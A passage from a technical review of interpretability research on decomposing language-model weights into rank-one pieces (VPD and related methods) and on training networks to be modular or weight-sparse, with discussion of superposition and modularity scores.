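Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), therefore adds an adversary that searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. The researchers call this version VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

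VPD also penalises pieces that the network needs often, because a single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated circuits. If two pieces write along the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is still rank one, so the earlier losses give no reason to separate them. The new penalty is

s · log₂(1 + s),

where s is roughly the number of text positions in a batch at which the network needs the piece. A piece needed at 50 positions costs 284, while two pieces needed at 25 positions each cost 235 together, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

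The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 main weight matrices, but only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

The table compares the model's loss with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

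| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

So about 2% of the useful pieces are enough at each position to produce recognisably similar text, but much of what the model learned late in training is missing. If the adversary searches for long enough, it can also still find a combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions have moved, was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

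Even a good decomposition may not fully resist the adversary. When circuits share neurons, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. An adversary could remove only the circuits with negative errors, and the remaining positive errors would add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance a good decomposition should have.

Several results suggest that the pieces could be useful units for a module search. In the second attention layer, every query and key piece spread over several heads. One pair of pieces was responsible for attention to recent tokens across heads, so a graph with whole heads as nodes would split this computation among several nodes. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the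 dictionary. Dictionary size should therefore distort Q less for these pieces than for learned features.

The roughly 10,000 useful pieces average about 415 per matrix, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. This is not obvious evidence of superposition, in the sense of a model with many more circuits than dimensions. However, some matrices may still have more pieces than dimensions, and some pieces may combine several circuits.

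*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) covers the largest models so far. It splits one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A sparse encoder finds features in the residual stream, and each feature switches one piece of the matrix on or off. The pieces have to reproduce their own matrix's output instead of the whole model's, which makes training easier in deep models.

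To compare this method with VPD, they showed a language model five examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than chance. VPD's pieces also fired on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for theirs. VPD might do better with more tuning, but these results suggest that it doesn't yet transfer easily to larger models.

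However, Cao and colleagues left out VPD's losses on the weights and on removing pieces in different combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The resulting pieces may be easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think they are separate parts of the original weights. Cao and colleagues also note that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so their method is in some ways closer to learning features than to APD.

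### Cost, settings and uniqueness

VPD still requires a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens.

The results also depend on settings, and Bushnaq and colleagues list six that usually need adjusting for a new model. The penalty on importance is among the most sensitive. In the SPD experiments on the network with 100 inputs, a weak penalty made several incoming pieces important for the same input. A strong penalty broke up the shared outgoing component into about one piece per input, though the output errors also rose. Choosing the penalty would be harder on a language model, where nobody knows the correct way to split the weights.

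The most serious objection is that different runs find different pieces. The researchers repeated VPD on the same language model with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. This figure understates how alike the pieces are, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, which were 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained on the model's final output did slightly worse than this, at 0.35 to 0.44, but those trained layer by layer, as is usual, reached 0.61 to 0.81.

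Some of the variation between runs is harmless, because a component of rank 50 can be written as 50 rank-one pieces in infinitely many equivalent ways. If this were the main cause of the disagreement, grouping the pieces into components should make the runs agree. Grouping raised the similarity only to 0.32, though the grouping may have been poor. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. In that case, a module would be convincing only if it appeared in most of them.

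### Grouping the pieces

A circuit usually involves several matrices, so somebody has to group the rank-one pieces into larger components. The SPD experiments used networks with known answers, which made the groups easy to identify. For the language model, the researchers wrote an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the shortest description. Its cost is

s₁(log₂k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂k + αr₂) + … ,

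with one term for each of the k groups. Here s₁ is the number of positions at which the network needs any piece in group 1, and r₁ is the number of pieces in the group. The logarithm is the cost of naming the group, and αr₁ is the cost of describing its contents. Merging two pieces that the network usually needs together saves a name. Merging two that it rarely needs together means describing both whenever it needs either.

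The setting α determines how readily pieces merge. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the network needs two pieces equally often. With α at 1, the two should merge if the network needs the second at least 13% of the times it needs the first. With α at 10, the threshold is 60%. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most pieces were interpretable on their own.

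Grouping therefore brings back the clustering problem in a milder form. Circuits that share neurons can now have separate pieces, which no partition of neurons allows. But each piece must still go into exactly one group, even if several circuits use it, and the result depends on a setting much like the resolution in Q.

The algorithm also groups pieces that are important at the same time, but these pieces may not interact, just as features that fire together may not. It can also miss a circuit whose pieces work at different positions, because it compares importances only at the same position. For example, attention uses a query at one position and a key at another.

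### Are the components modular?

No study seems to have measured this. The papers on APD, SPD and VPD evaluate reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, but do not report a modularity score for the recovered components or compare interactions between those components with a shuffled baseline.

The masks provide some indirect evidence of separation. If the network's output stays the same when unimportant pieces change in any combination, those pieces are not affecting the computation on that input. But this does not directly limit interactions among the important pieces. An average position in the language model has 205 important pieces, which form about 21,000 pairs.

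In one example, the researchers traced how the model closes an angle bracket. Removing two pieces lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 5%. They showed the main paths with 14 pieces but described the full computation as "far more intricate".

Cao and colleagues have already defined the edges needed for a proper measurement. They score the connection from one piece to another by multiplying two numbers. The first is the virtual weight between the first piece's writing direction and the second's reading direction. The other is the strength of the first piece's output averaged over all positions, with positions where the second piece is off counted as zero. They use these scores to trace circuits, such as the one that decides which of two names should come next in a sentence. One could also build a graph from the scores, search it for modules, and check whether those modules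 are stronger than the ones in shuffled graphs and reappear with other random seeds.

The hand-written network of rotation circuits would be a good first test here too. Its weights are a known sum with one term per circuit, so researchers could check whether the decomposition recovers the circuits and whether the grouping step keeps them separate.

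## Training networks to be modular

The methods described so far are used to find modules in trained networks. Researchers can also change training to make modules more likely to form, for example by penalising connections between groups of neurons. The resulting networks are easier to divide into modules, but each module may still contain many overlapping features.

### Penalising connections between clusters

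Filan and colleagues tried two ways to make networks more clusterable. The first uses the eigenvalues from spectral clustering. If a graph falls into four disconnected pieces, its four smallest eigenvalues are all zero. The smallest is always zero, so they added the next three to the training loss. The calculation was slow, so they tested it on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Each row of the table covers ten networks:

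| Penalty | Pruned | Test accuracy | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 95.7% | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 95.9% | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 93.4% | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 89.6% | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 |

These scores are for twelve clusters. In the pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of a cluster's connection weight that crosses its boundary from 59% to 46%, but accuracy fell by almost four percentage points. In the unpruned networks, it didn't reduce accuracy and it lowered the n-cut, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more. The penalty therefore probably worked mainly by making the sizes of the weights more uneven, which shuffling doesn't change.

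The second method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same but raises the share of their total size that lies between neurons with the same tag from 10% to about 46%. Fully connected networks became more clusterable, especially after pruning, with no loss of accuracy. In convolutional networks, a milder version had much less effect.

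Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler score. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups, pair the groups up, and calculate

C = (sum of squared weights within the paired groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

With k equal groups and randomly placed weights, C is about 1/k. They first measured ordinary networks, using a version of spectral clustering to choose the groups. With two groups, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored only 0.6, so they called its clusters highly enmeshed. They then trained networks to minimise

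prediction error − λ · (sum of C over the chosen matrices),

with λ set to 20 or 40 (the paper gives both figures). Here they fixed the groups in advance, simply by cutting the list of neurons into equal stretches. Starting from groups that spectral clustering had found gave no lasting benefit.

The change in C was large. These are the scores for Pythia-70m before and after two epochs of fine-tuning:

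| Number of groups | Expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The scores after fine-tuning show that the optimisation worked, but they aren't independent evidence of useful modules, since C was part of the loss. The scores before fine-tuning probably understate how modular the model was. For four or eight groups, they are slightly below the chance level of 1/k. The average score over all partitions into k equal groups is 1/k, so at least one partition must score that high, and the clustering algorithm did not find it.

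A one-layer transformer still solved modular addition perfectly when every part of it was completely divided into groups. In every layer of GPT2-small except the first, the researchers could raise C further without hurting performance in the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream than in those that write to it. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the penalty didn't reduce overall performance, but a modular version of the language model Gemma did worse than an ordinary one on chemistry questions.

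The main benefit was smaller circuits. For each class in CIFAR-10, the researchers removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it. The circuits that remained in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. They argue that the penalty can't have caused this just by deleting weights, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different modules. (With four equal groups in a layer of 64 by 64 weights, the number should be 3,072, but that is still only about 1%.)

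It is much less clear that the modules have separate functions. An earlier version of the paper reported that they specialised in particular classes, but the later version concludes that they "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". In Gemma, the modules did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry question. The results for GPT2-small are hard to interpret because the paper explains the same figure in two contradictory ways. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their score may work at the wrong level of detail. In the language models, the penalty covers only the MLP matrices, so attention can still carry information between the groups.

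### How separate the groups have to be

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman tested directly whether groups of neurons with separate wiring learn different functions. Their network has two groups of 100 neurons. The neurons within a group are all connected to one another and update their activations over five time steps. Each group receives a different handwritten digit. The network has to return one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group can therefore specialise in its own digit, and the groups can exchange a single bit recording whether a digit is odd.

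The researchers varied p, the share of possible connections between the groups that exist. Counting every connection equally, the modularity score is

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which runs from zero when everything is connected to 0.5 when the groups are completely separate. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- They retrained a small readout, fed by only five neurons, to see how well each group could identify each digit.
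- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised one digit, then counted how many lay in each group.
- They kept one digit the same and varied the other, to see how similar a group's activity remained.

All three measures rose as the groups became more separate, but two of them started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remaining. The third, based on weights, rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4 (about 1,100 connections). At a Q of 0.35, which would look like strong modularity in most networks, the groups could have almost no specialisation.

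These thresholds come from one small network on one task, so they may not apply elsewhere. But the task should make specialisation easy, because each group receives its own digit directly and needs very little from the other group. A penalty that leaves even a modest number of connections may therefore fail to make the groups specialise.

The scores that Golechha and colleagues report don't rule this out, because squaring makes weak connections count for very little. Suppose two groups have as many connections between them as within them, but those between them have strength 0.1 and those within them have strength 1. C is then 0.99. Without squaring, Q is 0.41, and under the logarithmic rule with a cutoff of 0.001 it is 0.10. If we count connections equally, as Béna and Goodman do, Q is zero. Squaring also means that training puts strong pressure on the largest connections between groups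 to shrink but very little on the small ones, and the small ones may be enough to keep the groups' work mixed.

### Charging for wire and smoothing the weights

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023, doesn't require anyone to choose the groups in advance. It gives every neuron a position in space and charges for the length of its wiring. The penalty is

λ · (sum over connections of dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|),

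where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. If some neurons interact mostly with one another, placing them close together saves wire.

The penalty favours short connections rather than boundaries between groups. A network where each neuron connects only to its nearest neighbours would also have a low penalty, even if there were no clear boundaries between neighbourhoods. Like the ring of units described earlier, such a network could have a high Q but no natural place to divide it. It would still be easier to draw than a fully connected network, which is useful in itself.

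Another spatial method gives neighbouring neurons similar weights. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested what this does for interpretability. They arranged neurons on a grid and added the penalty

α · (sum over neighbouring pairs of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²),

where wᵢ is the list of neuron i's weights. They applied it to the output weights of every attention layer in a vision transformer, which they trained to sort photographs into 100 classes.

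For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 neurons that responded most strongly, then copied these neurons' activations from an image of that class into an image of another class. They compared the effect on the class's score with the effect of copying 16 random neurons. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Strength of penalty, α | Effect of the top 16 neurons compared with random ones | Selectivity of single neurons (0 to 1) | Average distance on the grid between the top 16 | Accuracy |
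|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 times | 0.234 | 10.6 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 times | 0.235 | 10.5 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 times | 0.236 | 9.9 | 59.6% |

With the strongest penalty, the effect of the top neurons was much more concentrated, but individual neurons were no more selective for particular classes. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty organises circuits without separating the features inside neurons. Their selectivity measure uses only the 100 classes, so it could miss neurons that had become specific to a texture or a body part.

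The top neurons are barely clustered in space, though. Sixteen random neurons would be 10.6 steps apart on average, and even under the strongest penalty the top neurons were only about 6% closer together than that. The penalty also makes neighbouring neurons more alike, which suggests a less interesting explanation for the larger effects. Near-copies push a class's score in the same direction, whereas the effects of unrelated neurons partly cancel. Lange and colleagues suspected a similar problem with dropout. The result is also less certain because it combines 20 classes from only three runs. When the researchers compared the three runs as wholes, the difference was not statistically significant. In a smaller transformer, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

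Weak evidence suggests that the penalty reduced superposition. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's activations used 11% fewer features at a time with the strongest penalty than with none. But the network may just have represented less, because accuracy also fell, as did the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the activations' variance, from 167 to 142. The autoencoder figures also need checking, since the paper describes a limit of 32 active features but reports averages above 1,100.

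### Removing most of the weights

Weight-sparse training has produced the clearest circuits so far. It limits the number of nonzero weights, so each neuron has only a few connections, but it doesn't reward any particular grouping.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers this way on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited activations, keeping about one in four.

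They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could keep the loss at 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. At the same overall loss on code, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

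The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A different circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

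At a fixed model size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. As an alternative, they have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

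It is easy to see why a limit on weights discourages superposition. In the six-circuit example, each circuit uses two neurons, so it needs two input weights and two output weights. If it had its own neuron, it would need one of each. The table compares the cost of one circuit under three kinds of penalty, after scaling the weights to make each cost as low as possible:

| What the penalty counts | Circuit with its own neuron | Circuit spread over two shared neurons |
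|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, gives both arrangements the same penalty. A limit on nonzero weights strongly favours the first arrangement, but the network needs enough neurons to implement it. Six circuits with their own neurons require six neurons and 12 weights, while the shared version fits into four neurons but requires 24 weights. This may partly explain why wider models did better with the same number of nonzero weights. A wire-length penalty resembles the middle row, except that it also depends on where the neurons are.

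Even so, superposition does not disappear completely. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in the quotation mark circuit responded to a single concept across all the training data, but others did not. In the nesting circuit, they sometimes merged nodes that seemed redundant. They warn that merging can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here.

Later work has extended the results to individual weights and to children's stories. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. In a model trained on children's stories, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a circuit for one prompt and then for 15 more. For 14 of the additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the full model's behaviour, and the median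 was 12 neurons.

Small circuits aren't necessarily modules. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may serve different tasks, or they may belong to a larger module for handling text in quotation marks. Gao and colleagues have released their models' weights, so one could search the full graph for modules, but the results would need to be compared with those from shuffled copies of the graph.

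### Conditions for one source per neuron

Penalties on activity can also separate features. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly when this happens in a simple case. A network encodes several sources, which are quantities that vary in the data, such as an animal's position or its distance from a reward. The neurons' activations are weighted sums of the sources plus a constant, and can't be negative. A linear readout must recover every source perfectly. The best code meets these conditions with the lowest energy, which is the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

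The condition depends on the constant each neuron needs to avoid negative activations. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes one source with a weight of 1 needs a constant of 1, so two such neurons add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. A neuron that encodes the sum of both sources needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. If both sources are sometimes −1 together, that constant is 2 and adds 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a constant of 1.2 is enough and adds 1.44, so mixing has the lower penalty.

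For two sources s₁ and s₂ with their averages subtracted, the best code gives each neuron at most one source exactly when

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ · cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ · lowest s₁)² + (w₂ · lowest s₂)²

for every pair of weights that are not both zero. (This assumes that each source's lowest value is no further from its average than its highest value; if it is, we can flip the source's sign.) The covariance accounts for correlated sources. Surprisingly, the strength of the penalty on weights doesn't matter.

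Separate neurons for each source are best even when the sources are correlated, as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs in the data. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset where removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. The theory is this sensitive to rare points because it requires perfect recovery of the sources. When the researchers allowed some error, very rare combinations no longer affected the best code.

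They found the same pattern in networks with ReLU neurons. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When these two sources were independent, the neurons separated them, but only if training also penalised energy. Removing the corners of the data, where both sources have extreme values, made the neurons increasingly mixed. Correlations that kept the corners caused much less mixing.

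The theorem requires more neurons than sources, so it doesn't apply to superposition. Even with enough neurons, an energy penalty doesn't always favour giving each feature its own neuron. Suppose two features are each either on or off. If they are never on together, one neuron that responds to both uses as much activation energy as two separate neurons, though other neurons would then have to distinguish the features. If they are sometimes on together, the mixed neuron has an activation of 2 on those inputs, so its activation energy is 4, compared with a total of 2 for separate neurons. An energy penalty therefore does least to separate features that never occur together, which are the easiest to store in superposition.

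### What blocks do to superposition

A perfectly modular layer is divided into blocks of neurons, with no connections between blocks. This limits which neurons can interact, but not how many features can share a block.

Suppose we divide the four neurons of the six-circuit example into two blocks, A with B and C with D. Only circuits AB and CD stay intact, because each of the other four uses one neuron from each block. Alternatively, the network could dedicate one neuron to each of four circuits, which would remove superposition but lose the other two circuits.

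The network could instead keep superposition inside its blocks. Two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so two such blocks can hold six features. Dividing this network into its blocks gives a Q of 0.5, the highest possible score for two groups, but every neuron still responds to at least two features.

Confining superposition within blocks lets a feature in the first block be active at the same time as one in the second without interference, which the original scheme didn't allow. Researchers could also train a separate, smaller sparse autoencoder on each block, as Golechha and colleagues suggest. But they would still need the autoencoders, because the neurons are no easier to interpret.

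Larger blocks leave room for even more circuits. A block of n neurons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is more than n when n is greater than three. Dividing a layer of 100 neurons into ten equal blocks reduces the number of available pairs from 4,950 to 450, but this still allows more than four two-neuron circuits per neuron, provided few are active together.

Golechha and colleagues give a more general argument that blocks reduce the number of features a layer can represent. With n dimensions, one can fit at least about

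e^(ε²n/8)

nearly perpendicular directions, where ε is the distortion one is willing to accept. Because this is exponential in n, several small spaces hold far fewer directions than one large space. With ε at 0.5, a space of 768 dimensions has room for about 26 billion directions, whereas four blocks of 192 have room for about 1,600 in total.

The argument has two weaknesses. The formula gives only a lower bound on the number of directions that fit in a block, so it doesn't show that a block can hold no more. The argument also assumes that every feature stays inside one block, but a block structure in one weight matrix doesn't prevent earlier layers from spreading a feature over several blocks. Even if we accept the figures, 1,600 directions is still about twice the number of dimensions.

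The limit on computation is probably more relevant than the limit on storage. In the construction that puts many small circuits in one large network, the number of circuits depends on the number of weights. Splitting the network into ten equal blocks keeps only a tenth of the weights between two layers, so it should hold roughly a tenth as many circuits. A network using most of its capacity would have to lose some circuits, but one with enough spare capacity could keep them all and still share neurons within blocks.

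Modular training could reduce superposition in two situations. In the better one, the network has enough neurons for its features, and sharing neurons increases the penalty. Wide, weight-sparse transformers come closest to this. In the other, the blocks are so restrictive that the network drops features, which makes it less capable. If the network has many rare features and a fixed number of neurons, a penalty that only discourages connections between blocks will mostly confine superposition within them rather than reduce it.

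Such a penalty could even produce the wrong modules. Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, so training could push a network that is short of neurons to fill each block with unrelated features, as long as they don't need to interact with features in other blocks. The blocks would then be structurally separate but have no recognisable function. This might help explain why the modules that Golechha and colleagues trained did not specialise, though nobody has tested it.

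The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons would make a simple test, because it already shares neurons between functions when training penalises the fourth power of the error. One could divide it into five blocks, each with ten neurons and 20 inputs, and retrain it. If each block still computed all 20 of its functions, the division would only have confined superposition within blocks. If each block computed ten and ignored the rest, the division would have removed superposition, but the network would compute only half of its functions. Repeating the test with 100 neurons would show whether the network stops sharing neurons once it has one for every function, or whether that also takes a penalty on the number of weights.
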